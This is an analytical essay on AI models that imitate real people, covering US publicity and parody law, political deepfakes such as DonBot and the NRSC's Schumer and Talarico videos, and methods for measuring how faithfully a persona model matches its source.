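In November 1983 the pornographic magazine Hustler printed a fake advertisement for Campari, an Italian aperitif. The real advertisements interviewed celebrities about their "first times", which turned out to mean their first taste of the drink. Hustler invented an interview in which Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister and political commentator, described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse while drunk. Small print at the bottom of the page read "ad parody -- not to be taken seriously", and the table of contents listed the piece as fiction.

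Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the parody as describing actual facts, but it awarded him $200,000 for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a public figure cannot recover damages for emotional distress over a publication of this kind unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice, the same standard that Jeffrey Masson later had to meet. Falwell had argued that the parody was too outrageous to deserve protection. Rehnquist agreed that it was inferior to the great political cartoons, but he doubted that any principled standard could separate them. He wrote that a test of outrageousness would let jurors impose liability based on their own tastes.

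The decision depends on the jury's finding that nobody would believe the interview. Its story was so absurd that readers hardly needed the small-print disclaimer. If a chatbot speaking as Falwell had instead preached a plausible sermon and admitted halfway through to misusing church funds, listeners could have believed the admission, and the case would have given the chatbot's maker much less protection. Similarly, Alan Clark won in London because the spoof of his diary looked too real.

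Rehnquist also noted in passing that the actual malice rule does not apply to right of publicity claims, so courts have needed another way to protect parody from them.

### The transformative-use test

California's Supreme Court devised a test in a case about T-shirts. The artist Gary Saderup made a charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a slapstick comedy act, and earned $75,000 by selling it on shirts and prints. The comedians were dead, but the court later applied the same test to living people. Mosk (2001), in *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.*, accepted that the shirts were expression even though they were sold for profit. He also wrote that celebrities must not use the right of publicity to censor portrayals they dislike. The right protects the economic value of their fame.

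The court therefore asked whether the celebrity's likeness was one of the "raw materials" of an original work or its "very sum and substance". It took this idea from the copyright doctrine of fair use, which favours works that add something new. The reasoning is partly economic, since a fan who wants a picture of the Stooges will not buy a savage caricature instead, so the caricature costs the owner of their rights very little. Saderup's conventional portrait could easily replace an official one, and he lost. His skill did not help him, and Mosk cited an earlier case against an Elvis Presley impersonator, in which the court had found no creative component in mere imitation, "even if skillfully and accurately carried out".

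The California Supreme Court reached the opposite result two years later in *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003). Johnny and Edgar Winter, musician brothers with albinism and long white hair, objected to a comic book in which the hero shoots dead Johnny and Edgar Autumn, two pale, white-haired villains who are half human and half worm. The court held that the First Amendment protected the comic because the brothers were only raw material for a larger story. It did not matter whether the comic was technically parody, or whether DC had used the resemblance to attract buyers.

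Video games were harder because they aim for realism. The Third Circuit's *Hart v. EA* (2013) concerned Ryan Hart, a former quarterback at Rutgers University. Electronic Arts' game NCAA Football included a Rutgers quarterback with Hart's number (13), height (6 feet 2 inches), weight (197 pounds) and home town. The company pointed out that users could change the player's appearance and that the game contained much original work. The majority found neither point sufficient, because the digital Hart played college football in a college stadium, just as the real one had. It also reasoned that if an editing feature could excuse the copying, any company could add one and use any likeness it wanted. All the judges accepted the transformative-use test, but the dissenting judge would have applied it to how the whole game used Hart's identity.

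Sam Keller, another former college quarterback, brought the same claim in California over the same series of games. A trial judge rejected the company's free-speech defence in 2010, and the federal appeals court for the western states agreed in 2013, also over a dissent.

An earlier California decision that the Third Circuit relied on may matter even more for persona models. The members of No Doubt posed for digital versions of themselves in the game Band Hero, then discovered that players could make those versions perform songs the band would have refused to sing. The court held that this did not transform the likenesses, because they were still exact copies of rock musicians performing rock music. By the same reasoning, letting a persona model say things its source would reject does not by itself make the model transformative.

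### Why accuracy weakens the defence

"Ask Ruth Hale", the imaginary chatbot that sells a transport economist's advice to city councils, would do badly under this test. Councils pay for it because its answers resemble Hale's, and some will use it instead of hiring her. Its developer could argue that every answer is newly written, but the chatbot still does what the real person does for a living, like the digital Hart on the football field. Making its answers closer to hers would improve the product but weaken the defence. A comedian's chatbot called "Ruth Toll", which proposes charging pigeons for landing on the cathedral, has a strong defence because it is no use to a council.

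Accuracy has the opposite effect in libel, where Hale has no claim over a true statement about her. Making the model more faithful may therefore reduce a developer's risk of a libel claim while increasing another legal risk.

This creates a problem for critics who need an accurate imitation. For example, an opponent of road charges might build a careful model of Hale to show that her principles, applied consistently, would also make ambulances pay. The criticism works only if the model accurately reproduces her reasoning. A court that considered only how closely the model copied her would give more protection to a cruder attack than to this one.

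A California appeals court objected to that result in *De Havilland v. FX* (2018). The actress Olivia de Havilland, then still alive, had sued over *Feud*, a television drama about the rivalry between Bette Davis and Joan Crawford, in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played de Havilland. The court said that under the approach it rejected, "the more realistic the portrayal, the more actionable the expressive work would be", and held that the First Amendment does not permit this.

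The decisions are easier to reconcile if we consider what the realism was for. *Feud* used it to tell a story about how Hollywood treated women, while NCAA Football used it to let fans play as their favourite athletes. The Third Circuit refused to ask directly about a product's predominant purpose because it did not want judges to act as art critics. Mosk's point about substitutes avoids most of that difficulty. A judge can see that no council would buy the argument about ambulances in place of Hale's advice without deciding whether the argument is any good.

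### Don Beyer's chatbot

Publicity law seldom restricts political speech, and California's statutes expressly exempt political campaigns. The greater danger is that voters will believe something false about a candidate.

Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from northern Virginia, was almost certain to win re-election in 2024. Bentley Hensel, a software engineer running against him as an independent, wanted another debate. When Beyer's campaign declined, Hensel built a chatbot called DonBot to take his place, without asking permission. According to KSL's *Virginia congressional candidate creates AI chatbot as debate stand-in for incumbent*, DonBot's material came from Beyer's official websites, press releases and federal election data. The version Hensel showed Reuters before the debate used OpenAI's technology, but Suffolk University's *AI in Elections* reports that he then had to move it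 to other servers. After the debate, Hensel told Pope (2024), in *"DonBot" brings AI to this year's political cycle in Virginia*, that nobody could regulate such bots through AI providers because his used open-source models.

In the online debate on 17 October, DonBot faced Hensel and another independent, David Kennedy. The moderator had recently joined Hensel's campaign, which Hensel disclosed. DonBot answered in the first person, so it attributed policy positions to Beyer and presented them as the answers he would have given.

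Many of the bot's answers were right. WUSA9's *AI 'Don Bot' debates opponent in Virginia's 8th District* compared them with Beyer's websites and found that he had supported a ban on assault weapons, as the bot said. But the bot's answer on Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, was incoherent, trailing off and restarting with something about carbon dividends. In the earlier preview, the bot said it had not officially endorsed anyone for president, although Beyer had endorsed Kamala Harris.

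Viewers were unlikely to think they were hearing Beyer, because the organisers told them that the speaker was an AI model and it did not imitate his voice. They could more easily have misjudged how much of what it said came from him. In the preview, the bot had usefully pointed out when it was inferring an answer rather than using Beyer's words. But a viewer could still have taken the muddle over Medicare as a sign that Beyer had no clear position. At the end, Kennedy told the bot that they seemed to be "on the same page" about making a compassionate society, although Beyer himself had not agreed to this.

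Three Virginia lawyers and an election watchdog told Reuters that Beyer could probably do little to stop the debate, as long as it was not commercial and did not deceive voters into thinking he was there. That seems the right rule, since candidates could otherwise veto a new form of the empty-chair debate. But Hensel defended the bot as accurate, not as a joke. He was also Beyer's opponent, so voters had good reason to want a source for each answer.

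### Chuck Schumer's real words in a synthetic video

A year later, Republicans used AI to put a real quotation into an invented scene. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had told the news site Punchbowl News during a government shutdown that "every day gets better for us", and the site published his words only as text. On 17 October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which campaigns for Republican Senate candidates, released a 30-second video in which a lifelike Schumer repeated the sentence and grinned.

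Schumer had said the words, but the grin, the tone and the repetition were invented. The editing also made a remark about political strategy seem to be about enjoying other people's hardship. According to NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), Schumer went on to explain in the interview that Democrats had prepared to make health care the central issue, while Republicans had expected them to give in within a day or two. In the video, a narrator asks, "Really Chuck, how's that?" and the answer comes from news clips about military families queuing, control towers closing and food assistance running out.

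The NRSC argued that these were "Chuck Schumer's own words" and that the video let voters see and hear how proud he was. But there was no recording of the remark, so the video showed how the committee imagined him saying it. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the committee could have printed the quotation over a photograph. That would have kept the criticism without fabricating evidence of how Schumer spoke.

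The video carried a small, transparent "AI GENERATED" mark in one corner, and YouTube added another label. A viewer who missed both might believe the footage of Schumer gloating was real. Neither label distinguished the sentence he had really said from the invented performance, so a viewer who noticed them could wrongly conclude that he had never said it.

Schumer would have had a weak libel case under *Masson*, because the committee did not change his words. The German rule in *Böll*, which requires critics to mark their interpretations as such, fits the complaint better.

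### The 2026 midterms

The NRSC went further in March 2026 with an 85-second deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. The synthetic Talarico reads out the candidate's old social media posts about race, religion and transgender people. The posts were real, and the NRSC described this as Talarico "reading his own words". But in the NRSC's own transcript, the synthetic Talarico also adds remarks such as "So true, so true" and "Oh I love this one too!" Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, found no evidence that Talarico had made these remarks. A person familiar with the committee's thinking defended the use of Talarico's real words but had no comment on the additions.

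Those additions matter because they attribute a present attitude to him. Most of the posts dated from 2021 and one from 2013. A politician can regret an old post or want to qualify it, but the video portrays Talarico as delighted with all of them.

The committee could reply that the video is obviously a comedy sketch. A narrator introduces it as a "dramatic reading", and The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops* describes an echoing voice that repeats phrases from the posts and a scream familiar from internet memes. These clues would help the committee under *Falwell*. But the face and voice were so convincing that Farid doubted most people would immediately know they were fake, and he missed the faint label himself on first viewing. The clues also suggest comic editing, which people do with real footage too. Texas makes some deceptive political deepfakes a crime, but only within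 30 days of an election.

A later advertisement from Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, is closer to *Hustler*'s parody. It shows Talarico rewriting Genesis and drawing himself in crayon on an open Bible. In *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, Dale Leal (2026) found the voice and image realistic but the scene implausible. A notice about AI appeared after 20 seconds. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, used the same technique when he posted a fictional video of Donald Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs.

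An absurd scene can still contain a factual accusation. In Pennsylvania, the Republican candidate for governor, Stacy Garrity, ran an advertisement in which a synthetic Josh Shapiro, the Democratic incumbent, thanks "big, beautiful data centers" for making it possible. He also says that he fast-tracked data centres right after they gave him $5 million in political contributions. Viewers can recognise the speech as fake and still believe the claim about the money, so *Falwell* should not protect that claim if it is false and Garrity's campaign knew that.

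*The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) cites a count of 220 AI-generated political advertisements, mostly from Republicans, with $137 million spent on them by 11 October. The Wesleyan Media Project, which keeps the count, warned in September that its figures were too low. Four states prohibit some uses of deepfakes in political advertising, and 27 more require some form of disclosure. Requiring satirists to label their work raises its own free-speech problem.

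### The free-speech case against broad likeness rights

Critics of likeness rights worry more about the power these rights would give famous people than about deception. In a passage Mosk quotes, the legal scholar Michael Madow argues that people use celebrities as a shared language for talking about their own ambitions, identities and values. A celebrity who controls how others may depict them can suppress irreverent depictions and leave only the approved one. Because the right of publicity does not require proof of falsehood or actual malice, a celebrity could use it to punish criticism that is accurate or merely rude.

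Speakers who are within their rights may still have to spend years proving it. DC Comics won against the Winter brothers in the trial court and on appeal. The appeals court then had to reconsider the case under the new transformative-use test and partly reversed itself, so DC had to win again in the state's highest court. A large publisher can afford this litigation, but a student who makes a satirical chatbot of a university president probably can't. Written exceptions, such as those for satire and news in the NO FAKES Act, help less than they seem to if the speaker has to go to court to prove that one applies.

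The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked the full Third Circuit to rehear *Hart*. The International Documentary Association and the Organization for Transformative Works, which defends fan fiction, joined the request. Documentaries and much fan fiction about real people depend on recognisable portrayals, so a rule that penalises resemblance threatens them even when they mislead nobody.

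Performers reply that an imitation can take their livelihood without criticising anything. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1977, after a television station broadcast the whole act of Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball, without his consent. The Court saw no social purpose in letting the station have for free what it would normally have to buy. The Screen Actors Guild supported the owners of the Three Stooges' rights, and in *Hart* it warned that the company's argument would let a game maker put the Pope and the Dalai Lama in a violent shooting game as long as users could alter them. The Third Circuit noted that such a game might be transformative anyway, because of the contrast between spiritual leaders and extreme violence. Paul Lehrman's claim is a better example for the performers, because he alleges that Lovo sold a clone of his voice to people who might otherwise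 have hired him.

Authors' groups have not always sided with performers. The Authors Guild, the Dramatists Guild and PEN supported DC Comics in *Winter*, which is unsurprising because writers put real people in novels and plays. Companies now imitate writers too, as one did with Julia Angwin. A writer can consistently defend a comic that turns musicians into worms and object to a company that sells editing advice under her name, because nobody bought the comic as a substitute for the Winters' music.

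The critics are right about satire and commentary, which a consent requirement would damage most, but the performers have the better argument about substitutes. A law that protected people only against substitutes and deception would address most of both sides' fears, although courts would still have to decide close cases.

### Where a paid persona differs

Whether a work is sold cannot alone determine whether it may use a person's identity, since newspapers, novels and comedy shows all cost money. The Restatement of Unfair Competition, an influential summary of American law that the Third Circuit quotes, says that using someone's identity in news, commentary, fiction or nonfiction does not ordinarily infringe the right of publicity. It makes an exception where a name serves only to draw attention to a work unrelated to the person.

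People could build models of Ruth Hale to say or learn something about her or her ideas, without competing with her. A satirist might exaggerate her views to make an audience laugh at them. A newspaper might let readers ask a model how her position on road charges has changed, and show a dated extract from her articles beside each answer. A lecturer might have students argue against an imitation of her in a seminar. A research team might compare a model's predictions with her real answers and publish only the score.

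They can still do harm. The newspaper could print an invented answer as a quotation, and a student could cite one in an essay. The researchers could release the model to people who don't know what it is for. These risks are reasons to present and share the output carefully, but not to give Hale a veto over the work.

"Ask Ruth Hale" is different because its customers use it to get advice rather than to learn about Hale. A council officer deciding where to put a bus lane pays for the model because Hale's name leads the officer to expect a good answer. The lecturer would be in the same position as the company selling the model if she sold her imitation's advice to the council.

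## What fidelity to a person consists of

A customer of "Ask Ruth Hale" is paying for fidelity, a close match to what Hale says, believes or would say. A model can be faithful in one respect and not in another. Fidelity also differs from seeming human. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) points out that a chatbot playing an invented character can pass for a person without resembling anyone in particular.

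### The parts of fidelity

Suppose an officer in a small town asks the model whether to charge drivers to enter the centre. It answers: "Your town has 900 parking spaces and two buses an hour. Charge drivers, but only once the buses are frequent, or the scheme will be unpopular and your successors will scrap it. Traffic will fall by a fifth, as it did when I advised Norwich."

| Part of fidelity | Hale | The model's answer | Match |
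|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and style | Short sentences, with a statistic first | The same | High |
| Biographical fact | Has never advised Norwich | Claims that she did | Low |
| Stated position | Charge drivers, but only once buses are frequent | The same | High |
| Reasons | Without buses, people with no other way to get to work would have to pay | Without buses, the charge would be unpopular | Low |
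| Emphasis and omission | Always discusses poorer commuters | Leaves them out | Low |
| Confidence | Gives a wide range for any forecast | Gives one figure | Low |
| Willingness to say "I don't know" | Says that she has no data on towns this small | Answers as if she had | Low |

A test that checked only Hale's position would give this answer full marks. The wrong reason matters because it affects what the officer does next. If a poll showed that residents would welcome the charge even without better buses, the model's reasoning would support going ahead, and Hale's would not.

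Some evidence suggests that a model can learn a good deal about a person's opinions with almost no information about how they speak. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it predict each person's survey answers. When they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, which kept the facts but removed the person's way of talking, the share of correct predictions fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%.

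*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) scores six abilities separately: memory, reasoning, vocabulary, tone, sentence structure and consistency of opinion. The models tested did better on vocabulary and opinion than on tone and memory. It does not separately score omissions, confidence or admitting ignorance, which are harder to test because the tester has to know what the person would have left unsaid.

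Language models have particular trouble reproducing a person's ignorance, because they have read far more than any one person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins, which are models given one person's data and asked to answer questions as that person would. When questions had correct answers, the twins tended to know them all, while the people did not. An officer might prefer the correct answer to Hale's ignorance, but that answer would come from the model's general knowledge, so Hale's reputation would be no reason to trust it.

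### Dates, contradictions and audiences

A fidelity score needs a date for the person as well as for the model, because people change their minds. If Hale opposed road charges until 2015 and has supported them since, a model that blends all her articles may sound lukewarm, which she has never been. Even two weeks can change the score. The best-informed model that Park and colleagues prompted without further training matched 72.8% of the answers people gave in their first survey, but 70.7% of the answers they gave to the same questions about two weeks later. Some of that drop may have come from passing moods, since the model's information about each person also dated from the first round.

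People also contradict themselves without changing their minds. Participants in that study repeated only 79.5% of their own answers in the second survey. Some may have been unsure what they thought, and some questions may have measured their views badly. Hale might call £5 a fair charge in March and £8 in May because she has never settled on a figure, and no single answer from a model can match both.

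The third complication is that people speak differently to different audiences. Hale may tell a council in confidence that its scheme will fail, put the point gently in a newspaper and joke about it with students, without being insincere. A model built from her articles can reproduce only the newspaper version. Du and colleagues test public replies on a Chinese microblogging site separately from chat messages on Telegram, but they use different people for each, so their scores can't show whether a model follows one person from one setting to another. People answering a survey also have an audience, and Peng and colleagues found that digital twins tracked their humans less well on questions where one answer sounds more respectable than the others.

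A developer can deal with much of this by claiming that a model "matches Ruth Hale's published views on road charges up to June 2026" instead of that it "thinks like Hale", because a critic can check only the narrower claim.

### The record or the person's likely development

Suppose the model's data on Hale ends in 2025, and a large trial in 2026 finds that road charges hurt small shops. The model could repeat her 2025 view or try to work out how she would respond to the trial.

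Brunet argues that over long periods a model should aim for the second. The argument borrows from weather forecasting. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year, but a forecaster can describe the climate, meaning how likely each kind of weather is. A model with "climate fidelity" would similarly get the probabilities of a person's responses right:

P(response | the person's history, the situation)

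Such a model would sometimes disagree with the real Hale, but only about as much as Hale might have disagreed with herself if her year had gone differently. Brunet concludes that comparing the model with what the person actually did six months later is a category error.

That conclusion goes too far. One surprising answer from Hale proves little, but if the model keeps giving a 90% probability to answers that she then rejects, its probabilities are wrong. Brunet in fact recommends proper scoring rules, which compare probabilities with real answers. A common one is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

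Brier score = (probability given to "yes" − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if Hale says yes and 0 if she says no, and lower scores are better. If the model gives a 70% chance that she will still support the charge, it scores 0.09 if she does and 0.49 if she doesn't. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities.

When a model presents something as Hale's view, it is better to match her record than to predict her opinions, because readers can check the record and she chose to say what is in it. Brunet accepts that nobody can observe all the ways a person's life might have gone, so a projection depends on the developer's assumptions about Hale. It can still be useful if the developer labels it as a prediction. A model that updates her opinions without disclosing it will sooner or later report a change of mind that she hasn't had. Matching the record can also mislead,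 because "Hale supports road charges" implies that she supports them now, so the model should include the date she last said so.

### Accuracy and the test-retest ceiling

For questions answered on a numerical scale, researchers often measure accuracy like this:

accuracy = 1 − (average absolute error ÷ range of the scale)

Peng and colleagues give the example of a scale from 1 to 7 on which the person answers 5 and the model answers 6. The error is 1 and the range is 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. This measure can give fairly high scores even to answers that use no information about the person. On this scale, a program that always answered 4 would score at least 0.5, because no answer is more than three points away. Random answers scored 0.629 in Peng and colleagues' 19 studies. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore means little without the score of a model that has no information about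 the person.

For multiple-choice questions, researchers usually count exact matches. They then compare the model with the person's own consistency, known as the test-retest ceiling:

test-retest ceiling = questions the person answers the same way twice ÷ questions asked twice

normalised accuracy = model's rate of matching the person ÷ test-retest ceiling

Suppose Hale answers 100 questions and, when asked them again two weeks later, gives the same answer to 80. The model matches 68 of her first answers. Its normalised accuracy is 68 ÷ 80, or 85%.

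An advertisement could describe this result as "85% accurate", although the model got 32 of 100 answers wrong. A model would also score 85% if it matched only 51 of 100 answers from someone who repeated 60 of their own. Park and colleagues had planned to report normalised accuracy, but their main text now gives the model's accuracy and the person's consistency separately, which is clearer.

Normalised accuracy also needs a baseline. If the most common answer among transport economists matches Hale's on 60 of the 100 questions, a program with no information about her can reach a normalised accuracy of 75% by giving those answers. The model's information about Hale then adds 8 of the 20 points between that baseline and her own consistency. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) re-examined a set of digital twins whose normalised accuracy was 89.0%. Predicting each person's answer from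 the average of everyone else's reached 92.6%.

The ceiling is a practical limit, and a model can exceed it. Suppose Hale gives her usual answer to any yes-or-no question nine times in ten. Two separate answers from her will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always gives her usual answer will match her 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of about 110% (0.90 / 0.82). The model scores above 100% because chance affects both of Hale's answers but not the model's, so the score doesn't show that it knows her better than she knows herself.

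### Two kinds of correlation

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x stands for the human answers, y for the model's answers, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages. Researchers can sum over all the questions for one person, to test whether the model's answers show what that person agrees with most, or over all the people for one question, to test whether they show which people agree more than others.

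A generic model can do very well on the first test and fail the second completely. Suppose Hale and two other economists, Osei and Lind, rate four proposals from 1 to 7, and a model gives the same ratings whichever of them it is imitating.

| Proposal | Hale | Osei | Lind | Model, for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run more buses | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Build safer crossings | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Charge drivers to enter the centre | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
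| Close the centre to all cars | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Across the four questions, the model's correlation is 0.92 with Hale, 0.87 with Osei and 0.97 with Lind. Its average accuracy is 0.89. The model scores this high even though it has learned only that economists like buses more than they like banning cars. On the road charge, Hale is the keenest and Osei the least keen, but the model gives them both a 5. Since its answers don't vary, the formula for correlation across people would divide by zero, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as a correlation of 0.

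They also describe the reverse case. Two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A generic model answers 3 for both, and a personalised model answers 3 and 5, so both models are one point off each time. The personalised model is no more accurate, but it correctly gives the higher rating to the person who feels less in control. Readers therefore need to check which correlation each study reports before comparing two studies. Park and colleagues mainly report correlations across questions, and Peng and colleagues report them across people. Both teams average their correlations by converting each one to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], averaging the z values and converting the result back. For the three economists, this gives 0.93.

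Ahn and colleagues separate what is personal from what is common by subtracting the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the model's prediction. They then square the correlation between what remains:

de-meaned R² = [correlation of (answer − question average) with (prediction − question average)]²

The generic model gets no credit here because its predictions equal the averages. Hale's differences from the average are +1, −1, +1 and −1. They add up to zero, so learning that she is generally agreeable or critical would not help a model. It would have to learn what she thinks about each proposal.

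Real people seem to be similar. Ahn and colleagues surveyed people twice with the same questions, about four weeks apart, and found that 61.2% of the variation around the question averages was stable. Of this, 6.4 percentage points came from some people giving higher answers than others in general. The other 54.8 points were specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less. So a profile of Hale's age, politics and personality will miss most of what distinguishes her unless it bears on the question asked.

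The developer of "Ask Ruth Hale" has only one source, so it can't calculate a correlation across people. It could adapt a check from Ahn and colleagues, who scored each prediction against the wrong person. If Hale's model matches Osei and Lind as well as it matches Hale, the company has built a generic model of a transport economist under Hale's name.

### Automated scoring of style and consistency

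Survey measures don't work for free-flowing prose, and paying people to read thousands of answers is expensive. Developers therefore use software to score them.

A style embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a passage. The network's training places passages by the same author close together. To compare two passages, a developer calculates the cosine similarity of their lists, a and b:

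cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The main weakness is that authors tend to return to the same subjects, so a network can learn to recognise the topic of buses instead of Hale's writing. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) describes a training method that reduces this problem. The network receives two passages by one author from different conversations, and a third by someone else from one of those conversations. It is trained to place the author's two passages closer together than the two from the same conversation, even though those share a topic.

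Abbas tested the resulting embeddings on 600 texts. For each one, the software compared the opening with two continuations, one by the original author and one by an AI model, and chose the more similar. It was right every time on podcast transcripts but only 55% of the time on academic prose, where guessing would score 50%. It probably did so well on transcripts more because AI models write polished paragraphs where a transcript should ramble than because it recognised a particular speaker. The academic result is more relevant to someone like Hale. Style scores also measure almost nothing about content, since adding "not" to Hale's main recommendation would reverse her position and barely change her style.

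An AI judge is a second language model that rates how well an answer fits a person, given a description or samples of the person's words. The rating can cover opinions and reasons as well as style. Du and colleagues compared GPT-5 as a judge with three human experts on 50 items for each kind of judgement. When choosing the best match from four, the judge agreed with the experts almost as often as they agreed with one another (0.646 against 0.673 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). This is reassuring, but the sample was small and the experts often disagreed with one another.

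Model judges may also favour writing like their own. In Abbas's test, GPT-4o identified the human continuation 85% of the time when the alternative came from Meta's Llama, but only 68% of the time when the alternative came from GPT-4o itself. The style embeddings separated each model's text from human text about equally well, so GPT-4o's text was probably not just a better imitation. This possible bias makes one of Du and colleagues' results harder to interpret. With GPT-5 as the judge, a version of GPT-5 narrowly beat Claude Sonnet 4 at writing in character, but Claude was ahead on multiple-choice questions, which needed no judge.

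*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges give high marks to fluent, helpful answers that are out of character. The marks also changed with the judge, the scale (5-point or 7-point) and the randomness setting. In the hardest test, GPT-5.4 gave the in-character answer a higher mark than both plausible alternatives only 46.6% of the time. Ties counted as failures, which must explain part of the low score, because the same judge scored 79% when the researchers compared answers in pairs and counted a tie as half.

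Their remedy is to ask separately what the answer is meant to do, how it treats the other person and how it uses language, then average the results. This method raised a small open model's score on the hard test from 36.5% to 68.2%, though some of the gain may come from finer-grained scores that seldom tie. The test used personality types, such as "highly agreeable", instead of real people, and none of the three questions covers whether the person holds the opinion expressed. To catch the errors in the advice about Norwich, a judge would need Hale's employment history, her essay on road charges, and separate instructions to check the facts, reasons and omissions.

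## Whether people can tell the model from the person

A developer who doesn't trust automated scores can ask people to judge. In the usual test, judges see some of the model's output and some of the source's own words, and try to tell which is which. If they can't, the output is indistinguishable from the source's words. That doesn't prove fidelity, because judges only notice errors they know enough to recognise. Someone who has never heard of Ruth Hale would see nothing wrong with the claim that she advised Norwich.

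Passing as a human is easier than passing as a particular person, and language models now manage it even in less widely spoken languages. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges trying to tell a model from a human in Finnish were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Passing as a particular person also requires the right opinions, memories and habits, at least if the judge knows them. Brunet therefore recommends asking judges separately whether they are dealing with a machine, whether it is a bad imitation of the target, and whether it is drifting away from the target over time. Experimenters have so far asked their judges different questions, so their percentages shouldn't be ranked together. They have also used models that are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, though judges probably still make much the same mistakes.

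### The Dennett model

Researchers built a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett while he was alive and with his permission, according to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*. They agreed not to publish any generated text without his consent, and did not let other people use the model directly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, on millions of words of his writing. They then put ten questions to both Dennett and the model, including whether human beings have free will and whether dogs and chimpanzees feel pain. For each question, they collected four answers from the model without picking the best ones. A judge saw these four answers and Dennett's own, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

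*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports that the judges included 25 experts on Dennett's work. The researchers expected the experts to get 80% right, but they got 51%. Only one expert answered nine of the ten questions correctly, and none answered all ten correctly. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog did almost as well, with 48%. Another 98 people, recruited online, had to pick the answer of an "actual human philosopher" on five questions. They averaged 1.2 correct answers, or 24%.

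A score of 51% would be a coin toss on a test with two options, but with five it is well above chance. Suppose that an expert either recognises Dennett's answer or guesses at random:

share recognised + (1 − share recognised) × 0.2 = 0.51

The share recognised is then about 39%. This figure is rough because a real expert who is unsure can still rule out one or two bad answers.

The experts had the most trouble with the question of whether people could ever build a robot with beliefs and desires. Vice printed Dennett's answer and a generated one. One was that some robots already have such abilities in a limited form. The other was that today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they cannot act on what they store. A reader who chose the wrong answer would have attributed to Dennett nearly the opposite of his position.

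Other mistakes were less serious. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Dennett thought most of the machine answers were "pretty good" and a few were "nonsense", and he would "sign on to" some of the best. An expert who mistook one of those for Dennett's was still right about what he thought. The test counts that mistake the same as choosing an answer he would reject, so the score doesn't show how often the model misrepresented him. Dennett's own review of the answers is better evidence of that.

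### Invented answers on *Question Time*

On the BBC programme *Question Time*, audience members question a panel of politicians and other public figures. In 2024, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* that British people found answers generated by a language model impersonating these panellists more authentic than the panellists' real answers. The published version, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026), examines the content of the generated answers more closely.

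The researchers took 520 answers by 112 panellists from episodes broadcast in 2020 and 2021, and had GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, answer the same questions in the role of each panellist. They did not train the model on anyone's speeches, and gave it only the question, the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article and an instruction to reply in about 200 words, in a conversational tone. In June 2024 a representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers on five-point scales. The authenticity scale measured how likely participants thought it was that the named person had really given the answer in a debate. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand that AI had written some of the answers. Because participants rated answers instead of picking one, the results are compared with the ratings of the real answers, not with a chance rate.

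One group of participants saw one answer and the speaker's name, a second saw the real and invented answers side by side, and a third saw one answer with a Wikipedia paragraph about the speaker. All three groups gave the invented answers higher scores for authenticity. The effect size, which is 0 when neither kind of answer tends to score higher and 1 when the invented ones always do, was 0.55 for people who saw only an answer and a name, but 0.28 for those who saw both answers and 0.25 for those who had the Wikipedia paragraph.

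The effect was much larger for coherence and relevance, at around 0.8. But Herbold told 404 Media, in *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*, that the comparison was "a bit unfair" because the panellists were speaking off the cuff in front of television cameras. People ramble when they speak live, and some participants may also have rated the transcripts as less authentic for this reason, since they expect a prominent politician to be articulate.

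Participants noticed when an answer did not suit the person named, rather than believing anything with a well-known name on it. To test this, the researchers showed some of them a real answer with the name and biography of a different panellist, chosen at random. Participants rated these answers less authentic than the same answers under the right name (an effect of 0.39), and the gap with the invented answers was larger (0.59).

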